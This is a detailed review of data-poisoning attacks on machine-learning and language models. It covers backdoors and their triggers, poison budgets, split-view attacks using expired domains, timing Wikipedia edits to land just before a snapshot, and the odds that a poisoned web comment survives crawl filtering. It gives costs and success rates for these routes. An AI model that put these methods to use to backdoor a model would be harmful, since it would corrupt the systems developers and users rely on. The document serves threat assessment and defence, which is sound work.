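# The data-poisoning attacker: access, poison budget and knowledge of the training pipeline

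## What a poisoning attack is and how its attacker is described

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. An attacker writes or alters some of the data, someone else trains a model on the full dataset, and the model then behaves in a way that suits the attacker. A poisoned sample is a training example that the attacker wrote or altered for this purpose. A malicious data provider is anyone who supplies training data and deliberately inserts poisoned samples into it. This could be the anonymous author of a web page or an annotator under contract.

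Poisoning attacks predate large language models by more than a decade. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, dates the first known one to 2006. It targeted a program that generated signatures for spotting computer worms. An attack on spam filters followed in 2008. Its designers trained the filter on spam full of words from legitimate mail, and the filter began to reject legitimate mail.

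How worrying a poisoning attack is depends on who can carry it out. Someone who can get a few pages into a web crawl and someone who can rewrite the training code can both corrupt a model, but an experiment that lets the attacker rewrite the code is weak evidence about what an attacker could do with a few web pages. Researchers therefore describe the attacker they assume for each attack. For large models trained on collected data, they usually assume that the attacker controls a small part of the data, often under 1%, sees little of the training pipeline and is present at only one stage of training.

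### How a sample changes a model

A model is a function with a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters, written θ. Training starts from some setting of θ and repeatedly nudges it so that the model's outputs on the training data come closer to the desired ones. A loss function ℓ measures how far off each output is. With N training samples, each consisting of an input x and a desired output y, one step of the standard procedure, gradient descent, is

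$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla_\theta\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

where η sets the size of the step. The gradient ∇ gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and the step goes the other way. In practice developers compute the average over a small random batch at a time. Each sample adds one term to the sum, and that term is the data provider's only way in: the provider cannot edit the gradient, but can choose a sample that produces a useful one.

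Poisoned samples that make up about 1% of the training data can have more than 1% of the influence on the model. Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) tested this on small image models in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*. They took 10,800 pictures of dresses and coats and added 100 pictures of a dress with a coat laid over it, all labelled "dress". The poisoned pictures produced larger gradients than the clean ones. The gap widened when they retrained a model that had already learned the clean data, because the clean samples then produced little error and so little gradient. These are toy models on one dataset, but the mechanism is general enough to explain why a small share of odd samples can matter, and why it can also matter when they arrive.

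### Indiscriminate, targeted and backdoor attacks

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, illustrates the main kinds of attack with a classifier that distinguishes stop signs from speed-limit signs.

An indiscriminate attack is meant to lower the model's overall accuracy. Here the attacker adds samples that shift the boundary between the two classes, so the classifier labels stop signs in general as speed limits. Security writers also call this an availability attack, since it makes the system useless to everyone.

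In a targeted attack, the attacker wants to change the model's output on one chosen input, or a narrow set of inputs, without affecting the others. For example, a poisoned classifier might misread one particular stop sign but get nearly all other stop signs right.

A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. For example, an attacker might put a mark on some training images and label them "speed limit". The classifier learns to connect the mark with the label, so it classifies marked stop signs as speed limit signs but handles unmarked signs normally. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the poisoned model does what the attacker wanted. In this example, it is the share of marked stop signs that the model classifies as speed limit signs.

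In a backdoor attack, the attacker must also get the trigger into the input once the model is in use. *Witches' Brew* (2020), a study of targeted image attacks, treats this as a trade-off, in which the attacker has to alter both the training data and the input but does not need to know beforehand which image the model should misread.

The type of attack affects how much poison it needs. Targeted attacks and clean-label backdoors (whose poisoned samples carry labels a human checker would accept as correct) generally need a smaller share of the data than indiscriminate attacks, according to *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion* (2024). They are also harder to notice because they barely change accuracy on ordinary test data, whereas a successful indiscriminate attack lowers it enough to be noticed in the first routine evaluation.

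### The attacker's problem in two levels

Suppose the training set consists of n clean samples, D_c, and m poisoned samples, D_p. The poisoning rate is then

$$\frac{m}{n+m}$$

so that 100 poisoned samples among 9,900 clean ones make a rate of 1%. The poison budget is the most poisoned data the attacker can get into the training set, and authors state it as a number of samples, a number of tokens (the word fragments that language models process) or a share. Not everybody divides by the same thing. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, measure poison against the clean data alone, m/n, which turns their 3% into about 2.9% here. At that size the difference hardly matters. At m/n = 30% it does: the poisoning rate is only 23%.

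The attacker would like to pick the poisoned samples that lead to the most useful model. But the attacker does not train the model. The victim does, on the mixture, and with the ordinary aim of fitting the data well. That gives one optimisation problem inside another:

$$\max_{D_p}\; A\big(\theta^*\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta^*\in\arg\min_{\theta}\; L\big(D_c\cup D_p;\,\theta\big)$$

In the inner problem, on the right, the victim finds the parameters θ* with the lowest training loss L on the clean and poisoned samples together. In the outer problem, the attacker chooses the poisoned samples D_p, within the budget, so that the resulting model scores high on A, which can represent any goal the attacker has.

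For an indiscriminate attack, A is the model's error on clean test data. Cinà and colleagues point out that the two levels then conflict, since the victim minimises error and the attacker maximises it on data of the same kind. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants low error on ordinary data and, on the chosen input, low error measured against a wrong answer the attacker has picked. Both levels are then minimisations, and *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, writes the problem as "min-min". A backdoor attack has the same form, with inputs that carry the trigger in place of the chosen input. The victim's model can fit a small, unusual part of the data along with the rest, which may partly explain why targeted and backdoor attacks need less poison than indiscriminate ones.

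The direct way to solve this problem is to train a model on the current mixture, adjust the poisoned samples in the direction that improves A, and repeat. Koh and colleagues note that an exact solution is intractable and that even step-by-step approximations can be slow. One of their alternatives is to first choose a bad model that would still fit the training data well, then look for samples that would lead the victim's training to that model. *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) attributes part of the "underwhelming" record of indiscriminate attacks with small budgets to this need to anticipate the effect of retraining.

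Many attacks use no optimisation. Flipping labels at random, or putting a fixed mark on some images, requires no knowledge of gradients. Cinà and colleagues say fixed triggers take less effort to produce, but are possibly less effective and easier to detect. The two-level problem is best read as describing what the attacker wants, and what an attacker with full information could aim for, though a data provider rarely has that information. Koh and colleagues give the attacker in their experiments access to the clean training set, the test set and the victim's training procedure, while acknowledging that a real attacker might not have it. They do this because a defence that holds against a well-informed attacker should also hold against a poorly informed one. Although this is a sound way to test defences, it does not give a good estimate of how likely an attack is.

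### The questions in an attacker profile

Surveys usually sort attackers by goal, knowledge and capability. For someone whose only lever is data, capability is where most of the differences lie, and it helps to split it up. Once the goal is settled, a usable profile answers these questions:

- Which data can the attacker supply?
- How much of that data can the attacker get into the training set?
- What may the attacker change in each sample?
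- What does the attacker know about the data, the model and the training procedure?
- At which stage of training is the attacker present?

Limits on what an attacker can change can also affect how many poisoned samples the attack needs. Someone who labels images can change the labels but perhaps not the images, while someone who uploads files may be able to change the files but not their labels. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of malware detection, where an attacker can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform but antivirus software assigns the label. That attacker is limited to clean-label attacks, and clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned samples than backdoors with false labels.

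Studies usually call an attacker white-box if it knows the whole training pipeline, gray-box if it knows part of it, and black-box if it knows almost none of it. They don't all apply these labels in the same way, so the labels need checking against each study's definitions. *De-Pois* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) calls an attacker black-box if it lacks the training data but holds a substitute set with a similar distribution. *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience* (Wen, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) treats holding such a substitute as characteristic of the gray-box setting.

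The stage of training matters most for language models, which developers build in several steps. Pretraining comes first and is by far the largest. In it, the model learns to predict the next token on broad text, mostly from the web. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. Vassilev and colleagues illustrate the sequence with InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. After pretraining, its developers fine-tuned it on examples of ideal answers (supervised fine-tuning), trained a second model to predict which of two answers people prefer (preference training), and used that second model's scores to adjust the first (reinforcement learning). The post-training data were good but scarce compared with the plentiful, low-quality pretraining data. The two stages therefore expose a developer to different people. A web author may be able to reach the pretraining text but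 not the preference data, and the reverse is true of a contracted annotator. An attacker who poisons pretraining also needs the effect to survive everything the developer does afterwards.

The poisoning literature also describes two attackers who are not limited data providers. One is the insider who controls the training code. Cinà and colleagues discuss a similar case, an outside firm that a company hires to do all of its training. Such an attacker can poison as many samples as it likes, change the training procedure, or tamper with the parameters directly, so a poison budget means little. The customer never sees what data the firm used. But the model must still pass the customer's acceptance test, and an ordinary indiscriminate attack makes no sense because the customer would refuse the model.

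The other is the customer who fine-tunes a model through a provider's interface and supplies the entire fine-tuning set. The customer cannot influence pretraining or change the provider's code, but in the fine-tuning stage n is zero and the poisoning rate is 100%, so no clean samples dilute the bad ones. Vassilev and colleagues classify this access as control of the model, not control of training data, and associate it with attempts to remove a model's refusals. That seems right, because an experiment with a wholly malicious fine-tuning set measures how easily fine-tuning can undo a model's training and reveals little about what someone who contributes one sample in a thousand could do.

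### Budgets that authors have assumed

The poison budgets that published papers assume for the limited data provider differ by a factor of several hundred, and none of them are based on measurements of attackers.

Attackers are usually restricted to less than 30% of the training samples, according to Ramirez, Kim and colleagues (2021) in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence*. Chen and colleagues, who propose a defence, call a ratio below 30% "often mandatory". Cinà and colleagues, in their catalogue of attacks, count anything up to 10% of the training set as small and anything up to 30% as medium, so the small class includes attackers with a tenth of the data as well as those with a hundred-thousandth. Some indiscriminate attacks alter most or all of the training set. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (2022) objects that one such method applies only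 in hypothetical situations where the attacker controls everything.

Wen and colleagues, who study regression (the prediction of a number, such as a house price), cap the poisoning rate at 20% and are unusually open about why. They note that earlier papers rarely went higher. They also argue that an attacker in crowdsourcing or network monitoring could reasonably control only a small fraction of the participants or the traffic, and that beyond 20% the learning task would be ill-posed and the attack trivial. Only the argument about crowdsourcing and network monitoring concerns attackers, and it rests on plausibility rather than a count. The other reasons are precedent and mathematical convenience. Wen and colleagues nevertheless suggest that a defender who cannot work out the real poisoning rate may take 20% as the worst case.

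Koh and colleagues limited the poison budget to 3% or less. With 3% they raised the error of a simple spam classifier from 3% to 24%, even though the victim screened the data for outliers before training. Image studies have used less than 1%, such as the dress-and-coat experiment, where 100 poisoned pictures made up about 0.9%. Studies of language models have set the budget at 0.1% or less. Vassilev and colleagues give no percentage for language models, only a "relatively small portion" of the dataset.

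The assumed budgets have not become steadily more realistic, since the 3% paper appeared three years before the surveys that allow 30%. Much of the spread comes from differences in the attacks studied. An indiscriminate attack on a regression model needs a budget large enough to visibly change the average error, whereas a backdoor in an image classifier does not. Dataset size also matters, because a percentage that looks cautious beside the older papers can still be a generous assumption about a real attacker when the training set is large. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters might call for 11 trillion tokens of training text, and 0.1% of that is 11 billion tokens, a great deal of text for one malicious web author to place.

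## Who can supply poisoned data, and how much

Whether an attacker could fill even 0.1% of a large corpus depends on how they supply the data. The owner of a website can publish pages without anyone's approval, but cannot make a developer collect them. A Wikipedia editor contributes to a source that developers do collect, but other editors can remove the changes. An annotator under contract sends work directly to the developer, but only in small amounts.

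Researchers have measured how much training data buyers of expired web domains and Wikipedia editors could poison, though later papers overstated the Wikipedia figure about thirtyfold. For most other suppliers, the published shares are assumptions.

| Supplier | Controls | Does not control | What limits the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web author | Text on their own pages and posts | Crawling, text extraction, filtering | Filters and duplicate removal; moderation on shared sites |
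| Wiki editor | An article's text until someone reverts it | The snapshot schedule, other editors | Reverts, limits on editing speed, bans |
| Buyer of expired domains | The files at addresses a dataset lists | The list and its captions | Domain prices, file checks |
| Uploader of a public dataset | Everything in that dataset | Who uses it, and what they filter out | Adoption by developers |
| Annotator or data vendor | Labels, written answers, rankings | The developer's choice of tasks and final selection | Work quotas, review |
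| User of a chatbot | Their own messages and ratings | Which of them the developer reuses | The cost of accounts |
| Device in federated learning | Data on the device | How the server combines contributions | The cost of devices, caps per device |

### People who publish on the web

Commercial developers seldom publish the details of their pretraining text, but the Allen Institute for AI has published them for its open corpus, Dolma. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) reports 3,059 billion tokens, of which 81% come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Another 13% come from code on GitHub and 3% from Reddit posts.

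A web author controls every word on the pages they publish and can publish as many as they like, but has almost no control over what happens to the text after that. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, assume an attacker who doesn't know which pages a crawler will visit and has no access to the developer's code, data or model. The attacker can at most try out the filtering tools that developers have released. Graf and colleagues extend this profile to people who post comments on other people's sites. Commenters can write on many more pages but have no more control over what happens to the text once it is posted.

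Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, note that anyone can put a billion tokens of arbitrary text on a website, and in most of their experiments they allow the attacker 0.1% of all tokens. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a training mix of about 5.9 trillion tokens for a later model from the same institute. In that mix, 0.1% would be some 6 billion tokens, or about four million web pages of average length. For one author to reach that share, the developers would have to collect and keep all of those pages. Zhang and colleagues defend the 0.1% with a calculation about Wikipedia, not with a measurement of web authors, and the calculation contains an error.

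The pro-Russian Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish Kremlin-friendly news, may be a real attempt to reach language models in this way. Chatbots have cited its pages, but many chatbots search the web as they answer, and a citation found through search doesn't show that the page was in the training data. To demonstrate an effect on training, researchers would need to show that a model repeats the network's claims with search switched off, and does so more often than a similar model trained without those pages. Repetition without search would not be enough on its own, because the model could have learned the same claims from other sites.

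Another explanation for the citations is that chatbots cite the network where better sources are missing. If few reliable outlets have written about an obscure claim, a search will return whatever exists. If so, the network is exploiting gaps in search results, and cleaning the training data would not help. Although the citations are good evidence that propaganda can reach a chatbot's users, they are weak evidence that anyone has poisoned a model.

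### Buyers of expired domains

Large image datasets are often lists of web addresses with a caption for each. The maintainers leave out the images because storage is expensive and because they have copyright and privacy concerns. Anyone who wants to train on the dataset downloads the images from those addresses, perhaps years after the maintainers compiled the list. By then some domain registrations have lapsed, and anyone who buys one of those domains can serve a different image at an address still on the list.

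Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, call this split-view poisoning because the maintainer and the later downloader see different content at the same address. They note that researchers in a large body of earlier work assumed the attacker could modify the training set and studied the consequences. They asked whether an attacker with little money or skill could actually do it.

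"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" reports lookups of every domain in ten datasets, made from two data centres in May and again in August 2022. It counted a domain as buyable if every lookup failed and a registrar offered it for sale, excluding domains held by speculators. With 1,000 US dollars, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.02% to 0.79% of the images, depending on the dataset. At July 2023 prices, control of at least 0.01% of each dataset cost less than 60 dollars a year. For LAION-400M, a collection of about 408 million captioned images, 0.01% is roughly 41,000 images.

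Older datasets are more exposed. In PubFig, a set of celebrity faces from 2010, 6.48% of the data was hosted on expired domains, compared with 0.29% for one of the large LAION sets from 2022. New datasets are exposed too. Carlini and colleagues checked COYO-700M the day it came out in August 2022 and found that 1,000 dollars would buy enough expired domains to control 0.1% of its images. Compiling the dataset had taken nearly a year, and some domains had expired in the meantime.

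The buyer can choose domains by their images' captions, but cannot change those captions or add addresses to the list. To test whether this limited control was enough, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained an image-and-text model on it. An attacker could have bought the addresses of all 1,000 images for $1,000 in total. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen picture as intended in 60% of cases, and made a safety filter flag a chosen picture as unsafe in more than 90%.

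This attack affects only people who download the images after the attacker buys the domains, so the researchers also checked whether people were still downloading them. They bought six domains from each dataset, answered every image request with a "not found" error, and logged the visitors. They counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if the visitor requested at least 90% of its images on those domains and those requests made up at least half of the visitor's traffic there. By this strict test, they saw more than 800 downloads in six months that they could have poisoned.

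The researchers found no sign that anyone had used the method. In one dataset for which they held the original images, only one domain had both a new owner and visibly different images, and the owner was a speculator showing advertisements. In LAION-400M, about 4.2 million of 5.6 million domains hosted at least one changed image, so a changed image alone is weak evidence of poisoning. The researchers examined a few thousand of these domains, including the 700 with the most changes, and none looked malicious.

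The remedy is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of each image that changes if the image is altered. Anyone downloading the dataset can compare an image's hash with the one the maintainer recorded and discard the image if they differ. The maintainers of six datasets began publishing hashes after Carlini and colleagues contacted them. The researchers also added a checking option to img2dataset, the tool that made about three quarters of the requests they had logged. Three large datasets released after the first version of the paper still lacked hashes.

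Strict hash checking discards many harmless images, which may explain why not everyone does it. Of the 3.3 million images in a 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. The rest had changed, often for harmless reasons such as resizing, and a strict check would reject them all. Hash checking also doesn't catch images that were already poisoned when the maintainer first collected them.

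### Wikipedia editors

Wikipedia asks developers not to crawl the live site and publishes regular snapshots instead. Its editors undo most vandalism quickly. In the edit histories that Carlini and colleagues studied, about half of the reversions came within five minutes. But a snapshot preserves whatever an article contained when it was copied, so a bad edit made just beforehand stays in the snapshot even if an editor reverts it minutes later. Carlini and colleagues call attacks timed this way frontrunning.

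The attacker has to know roughly when the copying will happen. For the English Wikipedia it took nearly a day and went through the articles in a regular order, and the researchers could predict the time for most articles to within about half an hour. They made no edits themselves. They worked from 18 months of public edit records and calculated how many badly intended edits would survive if the attacker timed them as well as possible. In simplified notation, with D as the set of articles,

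$$\text{surviving share} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i\in D}(1-r_i)\,k_i$$

Here r_i is the chance that editors revert the edit to article i before the snapshot copies it, and k_i is 1 if the edit arrives in time and 0 if it arrives too late. Editing earlier lowers the risk of missing the snapshot but gives editors more time to revert the edit. With the best timing, the result was 6.5%.

Carlini and colleagues call the estimate conservative, and it partly is, because they assumed the worst case for the attacker wherever the exact time of copying was uncertain and allowed only one attempt per article. But they left out Wikipedia's other defences, and they say IP address bans and limits on editing speed would probably keep an attacker from reaching 6.5%.

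The formula gives the share of malicious edits that survive into the snapshot. To poison 6.5% of Wikipedia, an attacker would have to edit more or less every article. Dolma's copy has about 6.2 million documents, so this would take some 70 edits a second for a whole day, and about 400,000 of them would survive. An attacker who managed 1,000 well-timed edits could expect about 65 in the snapshot. The 6.5% is therefore a good estimate of how often a single edit would succeed, but not a realistic poison budget for one person.

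Wikipedias in other languages are often easier targets. Carlini and colleagues examined 35 of them and found that the surviving share was higher than in English for 22. The figures ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller editions take less time to copy, which makes the timing easier to predict. Datasets in those languages also tend to rely more on Wikipedia. The researchers repeat, however, that bans and speed limits make such high rates unlikely in practice.

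They suggested two fixes. Wikipedia could copy articles in random order, which they estimated would protect about 89.5% of articles if the copying took 24 hours. Or it could delay releasing each snapshot and apply the corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness. The paper's 2024 revision describes the fixes as proposals and reports no change to the snapshots.

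Even a complete fix would protect only new snapshots. Developers reuse old copies because it is convenient, and a bad edit in an old copy would be reused with it. For example, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the technical report on a later model from the Allen Institute, lists Wikipedia text from an earlier version of Dolma.

### Wikipedia's share of a training set

The poison budget an attacker gets from 6.5% of Wikipedia depends on how much of the training set is Wikipedia. Zhang and colleagues put it at 4.3% of the data for OLMo, the model that the Allen Institute trained on Dolma. They multiply the two figures and conclude that an attacker could poison up to 0.27% of the whole dataset by tampering with Wikipedia alone. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) repeats the 0.27% figure. But Graf and colleagues put Wikipedia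 at only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the newer corpus behind Olmo 3, which is about 1/64 of the 4.3% figure.

Most of the gap comes from an error in the 4.3% figure. Dolma's own table lists 4.3 billion tokens from Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks out of a total of 3,059 billion, which is 0.14%. Zhang and colleagues cite no table for their percentage, so they most likely read 4.3 billion as 4.3 percent. *OLMo* (2024), the paper on the model itself, counts tokens differently, but its figures also rule out anything near 4%. It lists 3.7 billion tokens for Wikipedia and 2,180 billion for Common Crawl alone.

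| Corpus | Wikipedia's share of tokens | Wikipedia's share of documents |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma (Soldaini and colleagues) | 0.14% | 0.14% |
| OLMo 2 mix (*2 OLMo 2 Furious*) | 0.09% | 0.20% |
| Dolma 3 (Graf and colleagues) | not given | 0.067% |

The rest of the gap, a factor of about two, arose because developers collected much more data from other sources while Wikipedia stayed about the same size. Dolma has 4.4 billion documents, and Dolma 3 has about ten billion before the final selection. Wikipedia's 0.067% share of Dolma 3 is between six and seven million documents, close to the 6.2 million in Dolma.

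With the right share, 6.5% of Wikipedia comes to about 0.009% of Dolma, not 0.27%. Developers sometimes train a model on Wikipedia more than once, as Zhang and colleagues mention, and copies of articles also appear elsewhere on the web. Either would raise the figure somewhat, but a developer would have to repeat Wikipedia more than 30 times to make it 4.3% of the training tokens.

The conversion also confuses documents with tokens. Carlini and colleagues estimated a share of documents, which the later papers report as a share of tokens. The two shares are about the same only if the attacker replaces all or nearly all of each article's text. An attacker who adds one sentence to an article of several hundred tokens controls only the tokens in that sentence.

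The correction weakens the case for the 0.1% budget, since 0.009% is less than a tenth of it. But Wikipedia is still a risk, because 0.009% is nine times the 0.001% at which Zhang and colleagues found that their simplest attack had a lasting effect. The mistake does not affect the main result of Souly and colleagues, who count poisoned documents rather than percentages. Older corpora relied more heavily on Wikipedia. It made up 1.5% of the Pile, an open corpus from 2020, and the same multiplication gives about 0.1% there.

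### Uploaders of public datasets

Someone who compiles and publishes a dataset can write or alter every sample and label in it, which is more control than any other outside supplier has. The difficulty is getting a developer to train on the dataset, since it does no harm until then.

Small datasets are hard to get into a pretraining mix. The developers of Olmo 3 considered a source only if it could yield enough tokens to affect the model's abilities at pretraining scale, which excludes a small poisoned collection offered on its own. Developers do reuse large collections. The OLMo 2 mix took its web text from one existing dataset and its code from another, and the code made up 83 billion of 3.9 trillion tokens, about 2%. A malicious compiler of a dataset that size would have a poison budget about twenty times the 0.1% that Zhang and colleagues assume. But such a compiler is usually publicly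 known and has a reputation to lose, and other researchers can inspect the files.

Poison in a large dataset may also reach developers who only use a smaller dataset drawn from it. Carlini and colleagues noticed that people rarely downloaded the billion-image datasets in full, because they used smaller selections that other researchers had made from them. Selecting by topic or image quality could raise or lower the poisoned share. Carlini and colleagues assume throughout that maintainers are honest, so their measurements don't give a poison budget for a dishonest one.

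### Annotators, data vendors and users

Contracted annotators write example answers for a model or rank its answers, and data vendors deliver such work in bulk. Post-training datasets are small, so an ordinary day's work can be a noticeable share of one. An annotator who writes 100 examples for a set of 10,000 supplies 1% of it. Work quotas limit the share any one annotator can supply, but they don't limit a vendor that supplies the entire set.

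Researchers disagree about how practical this route is. Zhang and colleagues consider it the more powerful but less practical one, because developers often check their private post-training data by hand. Souly and colleagues note that developers often gather fine-tuning data through outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, but say the feasibility of this is "less well studied". Neither group measured how much poisoned data a malicious annotator could get into the training set.

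Review will work better on some datasets than on others. Zhang and colleagues trained their own models partly on a public set of human preferences, but found that some of the answers marked as preferred were unsafe and had to filter them out with another model. Annotators make mistakes and disagree with each other, so such answers could appear without an attacker. But a malicious annotator's work would be harder to spot in a set that already contains bad answers.

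Users can supply poisoned data when a developer trains on their conversations or ratings. A user chooses what to write and which answers to approve, but normally does not write the answers or decide which conversations the developer keeps. A single account contributes very little to a popular service, so the attacker needs many accounts, and the cost of creating them limits how much poisoned data the attacker can supply. The number needed depends heavily on which data the developer uses, so the attacker's share of users is a poor guide to their share of the training data. In a hypothetical service with 100 million users, of whom 1% ever rate an answer, supplying 0.1% of the data would take about 100,000 accounts if the developer trains on everybody's conversations equally. If it trains only on ratings, 1,000 accounts may be enough.

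### Devices in federated learning

In federated learning, training data stays on users' devices. A central server sends out the current model, each selected device trains it a little on local data and sends back the change in its parameters, and the server combines the changes. Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, learns to predict the next word this way. The supplier is a device, or "client", and the attacker's share is usually the percentage of clients the attacker controls.

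In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argue that earlier papers assumed attackers controlled an unrealistically large share of clients. Papers on leading attacks assumed up to 25%, and some defences allowed for 50%. Gboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% would control 250 million Android phones.

They propose much lower shares as practical: 0.1% of clients for data poisoning, in which the attacker alters only the data on the device, and 0.01% for model poisoning, in which the attacker directly manipulates the model update that the device sends back. On Gboard, these shares still mean a million phones and 100,000 phones. They base the figures on how difficult and expensive it is to compromise many devices, not on a count of compromised devices, but the figures are far easier to justify than 25%.

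With these shares, a plain average, the simplest way of combining the changes, resisted data poisoning fairly well. Accuracy fell from 83.4% to 81.4% on a set of handwritten characters, by 1.5 points on a standard set of small pictures, and by 0.1 points on a set of shopping records. Model poisoning with a tenth as many clients lowered accuracy more, by 10, 3.7 and 9 points on the same three datasets. An attacker who can only supply data is noticeably weaker than one who can tamper with the training on the device.

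Simple defences helped a great deal. When the server used an existing robust method to combine the clients' changes, accuracy fell by less than 1% in most settings, even when 1% of clients were malicious. Capping how much data each client may contribute was also highly effective against data poisoning, because the attack relied on large amounts of mislabelled data to change the model much. Limiting the number of malicious clients would help less if each could contribute unlimited data.

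Shejwalkar and colleagues tested only indiscriminate attacks. Targeted attacks and backdoors generally need less poison, so an attacker who controls 0.1% of clients may be more dangerous than these results suggest. The researchers also considered federated learning among a few organisations, such as banks or hospitals, where a single malicious member is a large share of the participants. Data poisoning had no effect in their experiments on this setting, and they argue that contracts and professionally maintained software make model poisoning unlikely.

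### What companies report about their own data

Most machine-learning systems are much smaller than a chatbot, and their developers know where the data comes from. Between April and July 2023, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023). 71.6% said that third parties had no access to their training data, and 6.6% that the data was publicly accessible. Only 4.7% also let third parties submit inputs to the finished system, which a backdoor attack requires.

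Closed training data can still come from public sources. Among the respondents who kept their data closed, 47.1% used no public data, but 10% took more than three quarters of their data from public sources. An outsider with no access to a company's files could still write some of the public data that goes into them.

Grosse and colleagues compared the answers with the budgets in the research literature. Of 16 poisoning papers catalogued in an earlier survey by Cinà and colleagues, 13 altered 10–30% of the training data and three altered more. Of 32 backdoor papers, 20 altered 10–30% and 12 altered less. But fewer than 10.7% of respondents said that 10–30% of their data came from public sources. It was more common to use no public data, less than 10%, or a great deal. The researchers conclude that many poisoning papers study a situation that is rare in practice.

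If anything, the comparison favors those papers. The survey question was how much data came from public sources, and that share is the most that all outsiders together could have supplied. A company that takes 60% of its data from the web draws on a great many authors, and a single attacker might supply only a few samples. The sample also limits what the survey shows. The researchers recruited volunteers through social media, online communities and personal contacts, a third of the respondents worked at companies with fewer than 50 employees, and about a fifth skipped the question about public data. Their answers are a fair guide to ordinary industrial machine learning in 2023, but a poor guide to the developers of large language models, who take most of their pretraining text from the web.

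## How much planted material survives collection and filtering

Text planted on the web can affect a model only if a crawler fetches the page, the extraction software keeps the planted passage, and the page passes the developer's filters. An outside attacker doesn't control any of this, because site owners decide who can post, crawler operators decide which pages to fetch, and developers decide what to keep. Survival is therefore a matter of chance for the attacker, best measured as the probability that a single attempt succeeds.

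### From crawled page to training text

A crawler stores each page as HTML. Extraction software pulls out the readable text and drops clutter such as menus and buttons. Rule-based filters then discard pages that are, for example, too short, too repetitive or full of symbols. A language filter discards pages in the wrong language, and deduplication discards copies. A quality classifier, a small model trained to tell good text from bad, scores the remaining text. The order of these steps varies between developers.

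The Allen Institute has published counts for most steps of the pipeline behind *Olmo 3*.

| Step | Web documents left |
|---|---|
| Collected from 104 Common Crawl releases | 252.6 billion |
| After rule-based and language filters | 38.8 billion |
| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removal of near-copies and repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| In the training mix | 3.15 billion |

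About one in 80 collected documents reached the training mix. A distinct page was more likely to reach it, because the 104 releases contain many captures of the same pages, and deduplication alone cut the number of documents to a quarter.

Thorough deduplication is a serious obstacle for a web author who publishes the same page at a thousand addresses, since only about one copy would remain. But not all developers deduplicate so thoroughly, and they have reasons not to. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), which describes a large open web corpus, reports that deduplicating across all crawls removed up to 90% of the oldest data, and that the text it removed was better for training than the text it kept. *DataComp-LM* (2024), which describes another open corpus, reports that removing near-copies from finished datasets would have eliminated 85% of the documents in its own corpus and 36% of the non-empty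 documents in the first version of Dolma. A poisoned page that a crawler captured ten times might therefore appear once in one training set and ten times in another.

### Comments on other people's pages

Graf and colleagues estimated the chance that a comment on somebody else's page ends up in a training set. Their method, HalfLife, multiplies three probabilities:

$$P(\text{include}) = P(\text{injectable})\times P(\text{captured}\mid\text{injectable})\times P(\text{not filtered}\mid\text{captured, injectable})$$

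A page is injectable if an outsider can put text on it. The text is captured if it survives crawling and extraction, and the page is "not filtered" if it passes all the later steps.

To estimate the first probability, they scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 release of Common Crawl and found comments on 3.4% of them. For the second, they avoided posting on real sites. They took the stored pages, replaced existing comments with question-and-answer texts averaging 37.5 words, and ran the same extraction software that the Allen Institute used for Dolma 3. It kept 71.9% of the planted comments. They then applied Dolma 3's filters to the extracted pages. The rule-based filters passed 28.8%, the language filters passed 40.4% of those, and the quality filter passed 47.1% of what remained, which leaves 5.5%. The result is

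$$0.034\times 0.719\times 0.055\approx 0.0013$$

or 0.13%. (The paper's introduction gives 0.15%, but the published factors multiply to 0.13%.)

Most of the loss has little to do with the poison. Pages passed the filters 7.2% of the time with their original comments and 5.5% of the time with poisoned comments swapped in. Graf and colleagues say the swap had no significant effect, although the second rate is about a quarter lower. The filters score whole pages, and a short comment is usually only a small part of one. That may also be why survival did not rise significantly when the researchers had a language model revise the comments over several rounds using feedback from the filters.

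At 0.13% per page, an attacker who wants 250 poisoned pages in the training set would need 250/0.0013, or about 190,000 pages drawn at random from the crawl. Only about 6,500 of those pages accept comments, so the attacker would have to post about 6,500 comments. Extraction would keep the comment on about 4,700 of these pages, and roughly 250 of those would pass the filters. Each posted comment therefore has about a 4% chance of reaching the training set.

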